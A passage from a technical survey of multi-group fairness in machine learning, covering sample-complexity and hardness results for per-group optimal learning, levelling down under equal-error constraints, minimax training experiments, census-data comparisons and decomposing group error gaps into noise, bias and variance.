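Okoroafor's ε is the excess risk on a group multiplied by the group's share of the population, so an excess of 5 points on a group of 10% gives an ε of 0.005. To keep the excess within 5 points on every group of that size, the method needs about 1/ε² examples for each unit of VC dimension, or 40,000. The number of oracle calls is about the square of the number of examples, or 1.6 billion for 40,000 examples.

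Every method needs at least (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, even with unlimited computing power. The proof assumes that, for every group, the people outside it also form a group, and that H contains some rule h and its opposite, which guesses 0 wherever h guesses 1. For any group g, we can build a classifier that follows h inside g and the opposite of h outside it. A predictor that is nearly as good as h on g and nearly as good as its opposite on everybody else must be nearly as good as this classifier overall. A predictor that meets the per-group standard must therefore do nearly as well as every such classifier, which takes about d_G/ε² examples to achieve. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if H contains only one rule, we can use that rule for everybody and need no data.

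The output can also be a fixed predictor instead of a randomized one, using the same order of data, if a computer can sort people's features into a definite order. Okoroafor adapts the technique that Noarov and Roth used for panpredictors.

### Why the search is hard

Most available software finds the best rule for a given set of people but doesn't search for the group at the same time. An obvious approach is to alternate between finding the best rule for the current group and the best group for the current rule. Globus-Harris and colleagues use a search of this type, but it can get stuck. In the first example, suppose we start with h₀ for everybody and look at g₁. The best rule for g₁ is h₁, which makes 10 fewer mistakes there than h₀. On g₂, h₁ makes no fewer mistakes than h₀, so the search stays at g₁ and misses the pair of g₂ and h₂, which would make 14 fewer.

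Okoroafor proves that no way of using separate searches always avoids this problem unless P = NP, which would mean that a large family of problems that seem hard all have fast solutions. The proof uses the Max-Cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. Okoroafor constructs groups and rules such that choosing a group amounts to choosing a side for each point. The rule scores well only if it copies those choices, and the score of the best pair determines the largest number of links that can run between the sides. In this construction, finding the best group alone or the best rule alone is easy, but finding the best pair is as hard as Max-Cut.

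This shows that the pair oracle can be hard to build, but a learner might succeed without one. Okoroafor gives such a learner for cases in which each person belongs to at most k groups and a computer can list those groups. The groups' population shares then add up to at most k, so at most k/γ groups can have a share of γ or more. The learner samples people, lists their groups and keeps the groups that come up often. It then finds the best rule for each of these groups with an ordinary ERM oracle and combines the rules with a sleeping-experts algorithm.

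Suppose a group is everyone who shares certain values on any subset of ten yes-or-no attributes, such as women under thirty. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, groups, because each attribute can be yes, no or unspecified. Each person belongs to 1,024 of them, so at most 10,240 groups can contain at least a tenth of the population. The amount of data needed depends only on the logarithm of the number of groups, but the learner may have to train a rule for each group it keeps.

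The table compares the methods for a tolerance of 5 points and a smallest group of 10%. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the VC dimensions.

| Method | Examples needed | In this case | What the computer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothblum and Yona | 1/(ε⁸γ), times 1/δ⁴ | 256 billion, times 1/δ⁴ | Run a test for every pair of a group and a rule |
| PREPEND | 1/(ε³γ²) | 800,000 | Find the best pair in each round |
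| Sleeping experts | 1/(ε²γ) | 4,000 | Keep a weight for every pair |
| Okoroafor, any groups | 1/(ε²γ²) | 40,000 | Find the best pair, many times |
| Okoroafor, at most k groups per person | 1/(ε²γ) | 4,000 | Find the best rule for one group at a time |

### When every group has a perfect rule

All these figures hold even when no rule can predict the outcomes perfectly. Learning takes far fewer examples if H contains, for each group, a rule that is never wrong about that group's members. This assumption is called group-realisability, and the perfect rules can differ between groups. A single mistake on a member of a group then eliminates a rule for that group, and the number of examples grows with 1/(εγ) instead of 1/(ε²γ). In the case above, the number falls from 4,000 to 200.

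Tosh and Hsu proved this for a finite number of groups, using a version of their sleeping-experts method. They had originally claimed that a simpler method, a majority vote of the best rules for all of a person's groups, would also work, but they withdrew the claim in 2024 because the analysis was wrong. One problem with a plain vote is that the mistakes of many rules can add up in one group. Suppose that a group g is 20% of the population and that each group's rule is wrong about at most 0.1% of the population. Suppose also that g is split into fifty equal parts, each covered by a different pair of other groups, and that both rules in a pair are wrong about the same quarter of their part. The two rules outvote g's rule there, so the vote is wrong about 25% of g, although g's own rule is wrong about at most 0.5% of it.

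*Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extended the faster rate to infinite collections of groups with a finite VC dimension. Its method considers all predictors that agree with some rule in H on each group, and chooses any one that fits all the past cases. This set of predictors can have infinite VC dimension, which would normally make learning impossible. Learning is still possible here because the error on a group depends only on how the predictor behaves within that group, where it matches a single rule in H.

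Finding such a predictor is difficult because the rules chosen for different groups must agree on everyone who belongs to both. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard, even if the groups are few enough to list and it is easy to find a rule that fits any given set of cases. They start from a puzzle already known to be NP-hard, in which each line has three statements, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and the player must set the variables so that exactly one statement in every line is true. They turn each line into a group that contains its variables, and give the group one rule for each way of making exactly one statement true. Choosing rules that agree wherever groups share a variable is then the same as solving the puzzle.

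We can avoid this difficulty by fitting a rule to each group's cases and letting the rules disagree. A sleeping-experts algorithm learns which rule to follow. This takes a reasonable amount of time if we can list the groups.

Okoroafor adapts this approach to infinitely many groups when each person belongs to only a few. The rules vote, and each rule's weight depends on its record. The weight halves whenever the rule is wrong about a member of its group, and rises by half when the rule is right but the vote is wrong.

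Group-realisability is a strong assumption. It fails throughout the lending example, where even the best rule is wrong about 10% of group A.

### What many groups cost under this assumption

*A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) studies exactly how much the presence of other groups raises a group's error when every group has a perfect rule. It uses the one-inclusion graph, a tool from 1994. Suppose we know the features of n people and the labels of all but one of them, picked at random. The graph has a point for every possible pattern of n labels, and a line joins two points if their patterns differ for exactly one person. When that person's label is missing, the other labels fit both patterns, so the learner has to choose between them. A strategy is a choice of one end for every line. If a certain pattern is the true one, the learner's error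 rate is the number of lines from its point for which the strategy chose the other end, divided by n. For one group's error, we count only the lines where the patterns differ for a member of that group.

When there is only one group, some strategy always keeps the error rate at or below the VC dimension divided by n. Bergam and colleagues argued in March 2026 that a single strategy could do the same for every group at once. Their later paper, *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026), contradicts the general form of this argument, so the upper bounds they derived from it are not settled. It constructs cases with k groups, where k(k − 1)/2 is no larger than n, in which each group alone could have an error rate of 1/n, but any strategy gives some group at least (k − 1)/2 times that rate. In such a case with 1,000 people and 45 groups, some group's error rate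 is at least 22 times what it could have been alone.

The multiple is provably at most of order √n. At worst, an error rate of 1/n becomes 1/√n, which is the usual rate when no rule is perfect. If the groups are disjoint, there is no increase.

These results allow any set of n people. If the people are a random sample, the increase in error is far smaller. Bergam and colleagues show that each group's error needs to be at most about log² n times what it would be if that group were the only one, no matter how many groups there are. In their March paper, they give a simpler argument, which still holds, that some increase is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose there are 20 disjoint groups, each with 5% of the population, and we know nothing about a group until we see one of its members. On average, we have to sample 20 people to see a member of one particular group, but about 72 to see a member of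 every group. Guaranteeing a low error on every group at once can take log n times as much data as guaranteeing it for one group.

### Fast learning without perfect rules

Sun and colleagues show that the faster rate doesn't require perfect rules. They give two conditions, either of which is enough for a group:

- The best rule in H guesses the more likely label for every member of the group, and nobody's chance of the label 1 is too close to 50%.
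- In every cell of people within the group who belong to exactly the same groups, any rule that differs from the group's best rule has a higher average loss, by at least a fixed amount.

A lender would satisfy the first condition if each member of the group had either at least a 60% chance of repaying or at most a 40% chance, and some rule in H approved exactly the members with the higher chance. No rule would be perfect, because defaults would still be common. But a rule that made the wrong decision for one kind of borrower would make clearly more mistakes than the best rule, so the lender would soon notice.

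If a group meets either condition, its excess risk is of order 1/n(g) instead of 1/√n(g). For a group with 400 examples, leaving out logarithms and constants, that is 0.25 percentage points instead of 5. Under either condition, the lender can use the sleeping-experts method with a subroutine that has a sharper regret bound, and doesn't need to know which groups meet a condition. Groups that meet neither keep the 1/√n(g) guarantee.

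A clear lead for the best rule, measured over the whole group, does not guarantee the faster rate. Sun and colleagues construct cases with such a lead in which no learner can beat the slower rate.

### What remains open

The optimal amount of data is known in the general case, up to logarithms, but no method combines it with everything else a lender might want. The sleeping-experts method gives small groups the right guarantee, with a factor of 1/γ, but it has to list every group and rule. Okoroafor's general method can search infinite classes, but its factor is 1/γ². Okoroafor leaves open whether an efficient method can search infinite classes with a factor of only 1/γ, and whether far fewer calls to the oracle would be enough.

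We also don't know whether a learner can reach the optimal rate by searching for groups and rules separately, except when each person belongs to only a few groups that we can list. The hardness result covers only the search for the best pair of group and rule, so it doesn't rule out a learner that never solves that problem. For group-realisable problems, Ardeshir and colleagues ask for an efficient method that reaches the faster rate with any collection of groups of finite VC dimension. Okoroafor has found one only under the same limit on memberships.

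## What happens to each group when models are trained by each standard

A lender can close the gap between two groups' error rates by predicting better for one group or worse for the other. The size of the gap doesn't show which happened. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that the usual methods for equalising error rates routinely make the better-served group worse off. They call this levelling down when the loss to one group brings no gain to any other.

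### Why equalising recall lowers it for the better-served group

Their main example is an imagined program that predicts which patients will develop lung cancer. Its recall (true positive rate) is lower for Black patients than for white patients, so it misses a larger share of Black patients' future cancers. The hospital can raise recall for Black patients by flagging more of those the program was least sure about. This causes more false alarms, which do much less harm than missed cancers but at some point become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the hospital can still close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". It will then miss more cancers among white patients and find no more among Black patients.

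Methods that equalise recall tend to do this because many levels of recall would make the groups equal, and the methods pick the one with the fewest mistakes overall. Suppose that 100 white patients and 100 Black patients will develop cancer, and that the program flags 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. Three sets of patients are close to the cut-off:

- 16 white patients whom the program flags, of whom 10 will develop cancer;
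- 25 Black patients whom it doesn't flag, of whom 10 will develop cancer;
- 50 more Black patients whom it doesn't flag, of whom 10 will develop cancer.

If the hospital removes the flags from the 16 white patients, it misses 10 more cancers and avoids 6 false alarms, so it makes 4 more mistakes. Flagging the 25 Black patients finds 10 cancers but causes 15 false alarms, which adds 5 mistakes. Flagging the other 50 finds 10 cancers but causes 40 false alarms, which adds 30 mistakes.

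| Choice | Recall, white patients | Recall, Black patients | Extra mistakes | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the program alone | 80% | 60% | 0 | 60 |
| Equalise recall with the fewest mistakes | 70% | 70% | 9 | 60 |
| Raise Black patients' recall to 80% | 80% | 80% | 35 | 40 |
| Require at least 70% for each group | 80% | 70% | 5 | 50 |

A method that requires equal recall and otherwise maximises accuracy will set recall at 70% for both groups. The program then misses as many cancers as it did before. Requiring recall of at least 70% for each group instead gives Black patients the same recall, finds ten more cancers among white patients, and results in fewer mistakes.

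The conclusion changes if the hospital has a fixed number of scans, because each flag the method removes then frees a scan for someone else. But a classifier normally has no information about how many scans are available, so the method removes the flags either way.

The pattern doesn't depend on these numbers. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, Corbett-Davies and others proved in 2017 that, when scores are well calibrated, the most accurate way to reach equality is to lower the better-off group while raising the worse-off one.

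### Equal-error training in practice

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples that come with two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The Fairlearn example trains decision trees on the Adult dataset, a set of American census records, to predict whether people have a high income. They allowed the trees ten levels instead of four, so that the trees could treat men and women differently, and they asked for equality in three ways:

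| Rate to equalise | Group whose rate rose | Group whose rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who get a "yes" | Women | Men |
| True positive rate | Women | Men |
| True negative rate | Men | Women |

In each run, the gap narrowed partly because results got worse for the better-served group. A method from IBM's toolkit that reweights the training data also raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. Some of the toolkit's other examples failed to reduce unfairness even on the training data.

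We can't tell from four runs how often this happens, and researchers seldom publish the figures needed to find out, which are each group's rate before and after training. They usually report only the gap and the overall accuracy, and a smaller gap looks the same whether one group gained or the other lost.

Zietlow and others (2022) tested a range of published fairness methods for image recognition in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. Most of these methods narrowed the gap in recall by lowering average recall for every group, according to Mittelstadt and colleagues. This outcome is worse than in the cancer example, where Black patients gained something.

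The cause was probably a flaw in how researchers chose their models. None of the published methods that Zietlow and others analysed measured error rates on data held back from training. A large image model can learn its training images almost perfectly, which leaves almost no errors to equalise, so the training data can't show which model will be fairer on new images. The fairness methods made the models worse in general, and the gap between groups shrank as a side effect.

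In 2026, Tanji and colleagues found similar waste in employment models trained with an unfairness penalty.

### Minimax training compared with equal-error training

Diana and colleagues compared their minimax method, which reduces the highest group error, with the algorithm that Fairlearn uses to equalise error. Both methods reweight people's cases between rounds of training, but only the equal-error algorithm may need negative weights, which reward the model for wrong predictions about some people.

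Negative weights also cause a technical problem, because linear regression is only guaranteed to have a single best solution that a computer can find quickly if the weights aren't negative. For yes-or-no predictions, Diana and colleagues therefore used a substitute that works with any weights. It fits one linear regression to the penalty for guessing 0 and another to the penalty for guessing 1, then makes the guess with the lower predicted penalty. They used it for both methods so that neither had a better base model.

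They ran the comparison on the COMPAS records of 4,904 defendants, with groups by race and by sex at the same time:

| Method | Error rates across the groups |
|---|---|
| Minimax | 29.5% to 32.5% |
| Equal error | 38% to 39% |

Every group's error was at least 5.5 percentage points higher under equal error than under minimax, including the groups that started with the highest error. Once the minimax method had reduced the highest error as far as it could, the equal-error method could equalise errors only by raising the others. Among the simple linear rules available, it did not find a way to do this without also raising error for the worst-off groups.

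A designer who could reverse some decisions in the better-served groups might have equalised errors at close to 32.5%. The result therefore shows what a widely used algorithm did with one set of rules, not the lowest equal error possible. Both sets of figures also come from the training data.

The second comparison used hourly records of bicycle hire in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. The two models had the same errors for spring and summer, but equal-error training raised the errors for winter and autumn to the level of the worst seasons. The result does not depend on the data being about bicycle hire.

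Minimax training can also make predictions much worse for a well-served group. Diana and colleagues predicted rates of violent crime in 1,594 American communities, which they grouped by largest racial group. An ordinary regression had its lowest average squared error, about 0.005, in the mostly white communities and its highest in the mostly Black communities. Minimax training brought the highest group error down to slightly under 0.02, but raised the error for the mostly white communities almost to that level.

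This isn't levelling down by Mittelstadt and colleagues' definition, because the change reduced the error of the worst-served group. But the extra error for the mostly white communities was unnecessary. Each community belonged to only one group, so a predictor could have used the ordinary regression for the mostly white communities and the minimax model for the others. This would have been better for the mostly white communities and no worse for anyone else.

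Limiting false positives on the COMPAS data raised the overall error. A false positive here is a wrong prediction that someone will reoffend, which can lead to a mistaken imprisonment. The model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in the group where it was highest. Limiting the rate to 5% for every group raised the overall error to 39%. With no false positives, which a model can achieve by predicting that nobody will reoffend, the overall error was 44%. The designer can choose any point between these extremes.

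The minimax models worked about as well on new cases as on training cases when the groups were large. With a quarter of the bicycle records held out of training, the errors for all four seasons were nearly the same on those records as on the training records. On 50,790 records of internet connections, the highest group error was 0.22% in training and 0.29% on new records. The experiments most relevant to fairness used smaller datasets, and their published results cover only training data.

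### Training for every group at once

*Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* gives the clearest figures for per-group training, from a simulation of 100,000 people with 20 features each. Every person has one of three shapes and one of two colours, so everyone belongs to two groups. Each shape and each colour has its own linear rule, and a person's outcome is the average of their two rules' values.

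The table compares total squared errors for a single online regression for everybody and for the method that keeps one learner per group and chooses among them. The last column gives the error of the best linear rule for that group, picked after seeing all the outcomes.

| Group | People | One regression for everybody | One learner per group | Best linear rule for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
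| Circles | 49,857 | 38.8 | 24.3 | 23.6 |
| Squares | 30,044 | 29.6 | 14.8 | 14.1 |
| Triangles | 20,099 | 21.6 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| Green | 59,985 | 48.8 | 24.7 | 38.8 |
| Red | 40,015 | 41.1 | 24.6 | 26.4 |
| Everybody | 100,000 | 89.9 | 49.3 | 89.2 |

The single regression's error on the whole population is within 1% of the best linear rule's. But in every group its error is much higher than that of the group's own best linear rule, and for squares and triangles it is more than twice as high. With one learner per group, the error is within 9% of the best linear rule's for each shape and below it for both colours. The error can be lower for the colours because green circles and green squares, for example, can get different predictions from the same features.

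The difference was larger when a person's outcome was the lower of their two values instead of the average. The total error on squares was then 79.4 with the single regression, 16.1 with one learner per group and 15.2 with the best linear rule. The results also held when all the red people arrived before all the green ones, so they don't depend on the groups arriving mixed together.

The simulation favors per-group training because its groups were designed to need different rules. Per-group training gained less on the real data about medical costs and incomes, and every comparison is only with a linear model.

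### Tests on census data

*Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) tests a wider range of models on people who weren't in the training data. It uses twelve datasets from the American census. Nine come from California, New York and Florida, and three combine 18 states. The models predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000, has a job, or has public health insurance. The paper divides people by attributes such as race, sex and age in turn, which gives between 54 and 450 groups per collection.

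The experiment compares four ways of training:

- one model for everybody, chosen for its overall accuracy;
- a separate model for each group, trained only on that group's members;
- PREPEND, which builds a list of exceptions to a general rule;
- the tree method, which starts with a general rule and gives a group its own rule only if that is clearly better.

The tree method was at least as accurate as the other three on nearly every group, even compared with separate models, which each had to predict for only one group. Separate models lose accuracy in small groups because they learn from few examples. In large groups, the tree method can do better than any one model by using different rules for different parts of the group, such as younger and older men.

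Two of the California datasets show how the methods treat small groups. Race, sex and age divide the population into 36 smallest groups. When the rules were logistic regressions, a standard linear method for yes-or-no predictions, the two methods gave these groups the following rules:

| Dataset and method | Group's own rule | Rule for a larger group | Rule for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, tree method | 26 | 2 | 8 |
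| Employment, PREPEND | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, tree method | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Income, PREPEND | 28 | 0 | 8 |

On the employment data, PREPEND and the tree method were about equally accurate for most groups, and both were much better than one model for everybody. On the income data, the tree method was more accurate for many groups, because PREPEND had fitted rules to groups with too few people. The California income data include 1,585 people in the Native category, about 260 in each of its six sex-and-age groups. PREPEND gave five of these six groups their own rule, while the tree method used the general rule for all six.

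When a group is small, a model trained only on that group's data is a poor stand-in for the best achievable prediction. An auditor who trained such a model and found that it did no better than the deployed one might wrongly conclude that the deployed model already predicts as well as possible for the group. A better rule may exist that the auditor could find only with more data.

### Are flexible models already good for every group?

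The tree method's gains were largest for the simplest models, decision trees with only two levels. They were smaller for logistic regression, and smaller still for random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. A flexible model can learn that a feature predicts the outcome differently in different groups. For example, a decision tree can split on age first and then use education differently for younger and older people, which a linear model can't do.

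Pfohl and others (2022) and Gardner and others (2023) had already suggested that tree ensembles trained in the ordinary way predict well for many groups at once. The census experiments mostly support this. On several datasets, simple models did about as well as complex ones, and the training method made little difference. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* suggests that, on these datasets, the models may already be close to the lowest error achievable from the recorded features.

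The California employment data are an exception. There, the tree method with logistic regressions was substantially more accurate than an ordinary random forest on almost every group. The forest could in principle have learned the same distinctions, but it didn't with ordinary training. The experiment used the software's default settings for the forest, so careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

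Ordinary training of a flexible model is a strong starting point, but it doesn't guarantee the best achievable predictions for any particular group. A designer can check by trying to find a better rule for each group and testing it on new people. Failing to find one is only modest evidence that the model is optimal, because the check covers only the rules the designer tried and the features in the data.

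The experiments described here date from 2020 to 2024. Apart from the work on images, they used small models on tabular data, and none tested a language model. In later work, the 2025 comparison of separate and pooled classifiers on skin images found no advantage for the separate ones.

### Can levelling down be justified?

Philosophers were debating levelling down long before machine learning. If equality is good in itself, then a city that abolishes public housing so that everyone equally lacks access to it improves things in at least one respect. The levelling-down objection is that a change can't be an improvement in any respect if it makes nobody better off. It is based on the idea that outcomes are good or bad only because of how they affect people.

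Christiano and Braynen describe an extreme case in which a lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard. If only equality mattered, it would be better for all three to drown than for two to survive.

Most egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several. A pluralist can say that abolishing public housing is better for equality but much worse for people's welfare, and so worse overall. This answers the objection as a criticism of egalitarian theory, but gives little support to levelling down in cancer screening. The pluralist still has to say how many missed cancers a smaller gap is worth, and a training method that treats equality as a fixed requirement does not weigh one against the other.

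Kuppler and others, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues cite as explicit defenders of strict equality, see no obvious reason why some people should deserve a higher chance of a wrong prediction than others. This is a good argument for dividing a fixed number of mistakes evenly, but levelling down adds mistakes without helping the people who already had the worst predictions.

A more practical defence is that some groups can't catch up while others keep unfair advantages. Colleges in the United States have often spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's. They can't afford to raise every team's budget to match the largest, so a fairer system may have to cut those. The cuts help because other teams can use the money. Lowering accuracy for one group usually doesn't help another in this way, because finding a white patient's cancer doesn't make a Black patient's cancer harder to find.

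Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County in Oregon, faced with a lawsuit over marriage licences for same-sex couples, stopped issuing licences to anybody until the courts had settled the state's marriage law. According to the legal scholar Deborah Brake, gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. The halt was temporary and was meant to help extend marriage to everyone.

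Mittelstadt and colleagues think a developer could protest by making a model worse for the majority, so that no company will want to deploy it until it works acceptably for everyone. Hardt and colleagues' incentive argument also relies on poor predictions leaving the decision maker worse off. The developer's protest has the advantage that it can happen before anyone depends on the model, so no patient has to receive worse care because of it.

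These defences depend on a purpose that people can see. In 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. Black and white residents then had equal access, since nobody had a city pool. But Black residents could see that the city preferred having no pools to sharing them, so the closure insulted them and gave them nothing. Benton County also withdrew a benefit from everybody, but its decision had the opposite meaning.

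When a toolkit lowers a group's recall, usually nobody intends it as a protest. The developer may not know about the loss, and others can't see it in a report that gives only the size of the gap, so it puts little pressure on the company to do better. A strict egalitarian could still accept the result, as could someone bound by a law that requires strict equality. Others would need evidence that the loss achieves something, which the standard reports don't contain.

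### Minimum rates for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum rate constraints. The designer picks a rate that matters, such as recall, and a level c that is the least anyone should accept:

rate(f | g) ≥ c, for every group g.

Lowering a well-served group's rate never helps meet the standard of best achievable prediction for every group. A group's rate should fall only if that is necessary to raise another group's.

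One experiment on the Adult data used separate cut-offs for men and women on the same score. It tried many pairs of cut-offs and kept only those for which no other pair was both fairer and more accurate. When fairness was measured by the gap between the two groups' shares of "yes" decisions, the men's share fell steadily as the gap closed. When it was measured by the lower of the two shares, the women's share rose until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. The pattern was the same with the true negative rate.

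They then compared three ways of increasing the share of "yes" decisions for women:

| Method | Women's share | Men's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equality | Rises part of the way | Falls to match |
| Minimum rate, at the level women reach under ordinary equality | Rises by the same amount | Doesn't change |
| Minimum rate, at the men's original level | Rises all the way | Doesn't change |

Accuracy for men fell only under ordinary equality. This was levelling down, because women could have had the same share without any loss to men. But raising women's share enough to close the gap completely reduced overall accuracy more than ordinary equality did. The cancer example shows the same pattern, with equal recall at 80% causing 35 extra mistakes and equal recall at 70% causing 9. These results are for training data, because noise made the pattern harder to see in new data.

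A model can meet the proposal's minimum rate of "yes" decisions or minimum recall by predicting "yes" for everybody, so the designer must also aim for accuracy. Counting a "yes" as a benefit is also doubtful in lending, where Liu and colleagues showed that extra loans to likely defaulters can leave a group worse off. Separate cut-offs for different groups may be illegal, as they may be in post-processing.

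Choosing the minimum rate c is a moral decision, and the right level depends on the harm each mistake does. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare two uses of face recognition. If police use it to look for wanted people in a crowd, a false positive may lead to an unjustified arrest. If the authorities use it to check that people on visas are reporting as required, a false negative may lead to deportation. Setting a minimum for the same rate in both cases would protect people in one and miss the main danger in the other.

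Diana and colleagues had already set a minimum standard for accuracy by minimising overall error while keeping every group's error below a limit. Such a minimum gives groups different grounds for complaint than per-group optimality does. Suppose the lender must be right about at least 85% of each group. The per-group predictor, which is right about 90% of A and 80% of B, misses this minimum, although no available rule would do better for B. B's members therefore have a complaint they couldn't make under Blum and Lykouris's standard, and the lender can resolve it only with better data or better rules.

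If the minimum is 75% instead, a lender that predicts correctly for 75% of A meets it, even though rule 1 would be correct for 90%. A's members have no complaint under the minimum, but they can point to rule 1 as a witness that better predictions for them are possible. A lender could adopt both requirements, since improving predictions for either group never makes it harder to meet the minimum.

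## What the per-group standard can miss

Under per-group optimality, a group has grounds for complaint only if H contains a rule that works better for that group. Suppose H in the lending example contained rule 1 and not rule 2. The lender would use rule 1 for everyone and be wrong about 10% of group A and 35% of group B. Rule 1's excess risk would be zero on both groups, so neither would have a complaint. How much the standard protects a group therefore depends on who chooses the rules in H and what information the data include about the group's members.

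### Weak benchmarks and missing features

Rothblum and Yona warn that a decision maker who wants to discriminate against a group could exploit the per-group standard. They could leave good rules out of H, or delete the features that identify the group's members so that nobody can define the group from the remaining features. Rothblum and Yona recommend scrutinising the choice of groups and the choice of rules separately, because a small excess risk means little if either choice is bad.

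Deleting features can also weaken the benchmark. Half of B's applicants repay, so if the lender deleted every feature that helps tell B's repayers from its defaulters, any rule would misclassify half of B's applicants on average. Approving everyone in B would then have zero excess risk, even if H contained every possible rule, because no rule can use a feature the lender doesn't have.

Policymakers also remove features for good reasons, including fairness. Liang and colleagues model a policymaker who can ban an input, make it coarser or add noise to it, while somebody else, such as a hospital, chooses the most accurate algorithm that uses the resulting inputs. If the algorithm can use group membership, a complete ban on any other input that matters for decisions is always worse for the policymaker than some partial restriction, whatever balance of accuracy and equality the policymaker wants.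 If it can't, a complete ban is sometimes best. For example, some policymakers might do best to exclude test scores from college admissions now that American colleges can't consider race.

### Finding the cause of a gap

If B's error is higher than A's and nobody knows a better rule for B, the lender may still be able to do something about it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag give a way to find out what. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018), they split each group's average error into three parts:

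- Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the recorded features.
- Bias is the extra error that arises when the model's typical prediction, over many possible training sets, differs from the best possible one.
- Variance is the extra error that arises because the model's predictions depend on which people happened to be in the training data.

The gap between two groups is then

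|(noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B)|.

Under squared loss, error is the sum of bias, variance and noise. Under 0-1 loss, variance can reduce the error, because when a model's typical prediction for a person is wrong, a version of the model that predicts differently will be right.

Each part has its own remedy. The lender can reduce noise by recording new features, bias by using a more flexible kind of model, and variance by collecting data on more people. Take an invented example with squared loss, in which the bias is no larger than that of the best rule in H:

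| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | Counts towards excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.06 | 0.10 | No |
| Bias of the best rule in H | 0.01 | 0.03 | No |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Total | 0.08 | 0.18 | |

The gap is 0.10, but group B can object only to the 0.05 that comes from variance. If the lender removed all the variance, the predictor would meet the per-group standard exactly, and the gap would still be 0.06. New features and more flexible rules could narrow the gap further, but the standard doesn't require the lender to look for them.

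Equal-error methods have the opposite weakness. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error on both without new information or additional bias or variance. They think adding bias or variance makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible one and nobody can measure anything more.

To estimate how much new data would help, Chen and colleagues train a model on samples of different sizes and fit a curve to each group's error:

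error = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of people from the group. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the level at which more data of the same kind stops helping. If β is 1/2, for instance, four times as much data halves the first term.

One study used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Its model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and extrapolating from these results suggested that it would settle at about 4 points. The model also wrongly labeled 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women as high earners, and extrapolation put that gap at about 8 points even with unlimited data. In managerial jobs, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men, so dividing these jobs into finer categories might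 help.

Noise is hard to measure. On the same data, one method estimated the noise for men at between 10% and 19%, and another at no more than 4%. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one is wrong, although every method gave higher estimates for men than for women. This makes it hard to check a lender's claim that a gap between groups is due to noise.

A group's size doesn't determine how accurate its predictions are. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. White patients were 70.8% of the total, but Hispanic patients, at 3.4%, had the lowest error. Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. By contrast, when they predicted book ratings from review text, the average squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors, and learning curves suggested that more data on female authors could close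 the gap completely.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Chen and colleagues leave aside errors in the labels, which can make a predictor look fair to every group when it isn't. A well-known case is a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The program predicted the cost of care instead of illness, and health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because access to care is unequal. Removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

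Comparing error rates can't reveal the problem. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients, 50 of whom are ill. The health system spends heavily on all 50 ill patients in A but on only 20 in B. A program that predicts high spending perfectly makes no errors in either group, yet it doesn't flag 30 of the ill patients in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 50 | 50 |
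| Patients with high spending, all flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Error in predicting spending | 0% | 0% |
| Error in predicting illness | 0% | 30% |

If the label is spending, the program meets per-group optimality, minimax fairness and every equal-error criterion. A rule that found all 50 ill patients in group B would be wrong about 30% of the group according to the records, so group B couldn't use it to show that the program fails per-group optimality.

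With some kinds of bad records, however, equal-error criteria do better. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that, according to several earlier papers, including one by Blum and Stangl, fairness constraints can undo errors in training data and even improve accuracy. Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, half the applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half have a 10% chance. The records wrongly list half of B's repayers, picked at random, as defaulters. The better half of B then seems to have only a 45% chance of repaying, so the rule with the lowest recorded error for B refuses everyone. Its recorded error is 25%, but it is actually wrong about 50% of B.

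Equal opportunity leads to a better decision here. Approving the better half of A means approving 90% of A's repayers, so the lender must also approve 90% of B's recorded repayers. Because these are a random sample of B's real repayers, the lender approves 90% of the real repayers too. Unless B is much larger than A, the rule that meets this requirement with the fewest recorded mistakes approves the better half of B, and its decisions are actually wrong for only 10% of the group. Equal opportunity helps here because the mistakes in the records are random. In the hospital example, the mistakes depend on which patients got care, and equal opportunity doesn't help.

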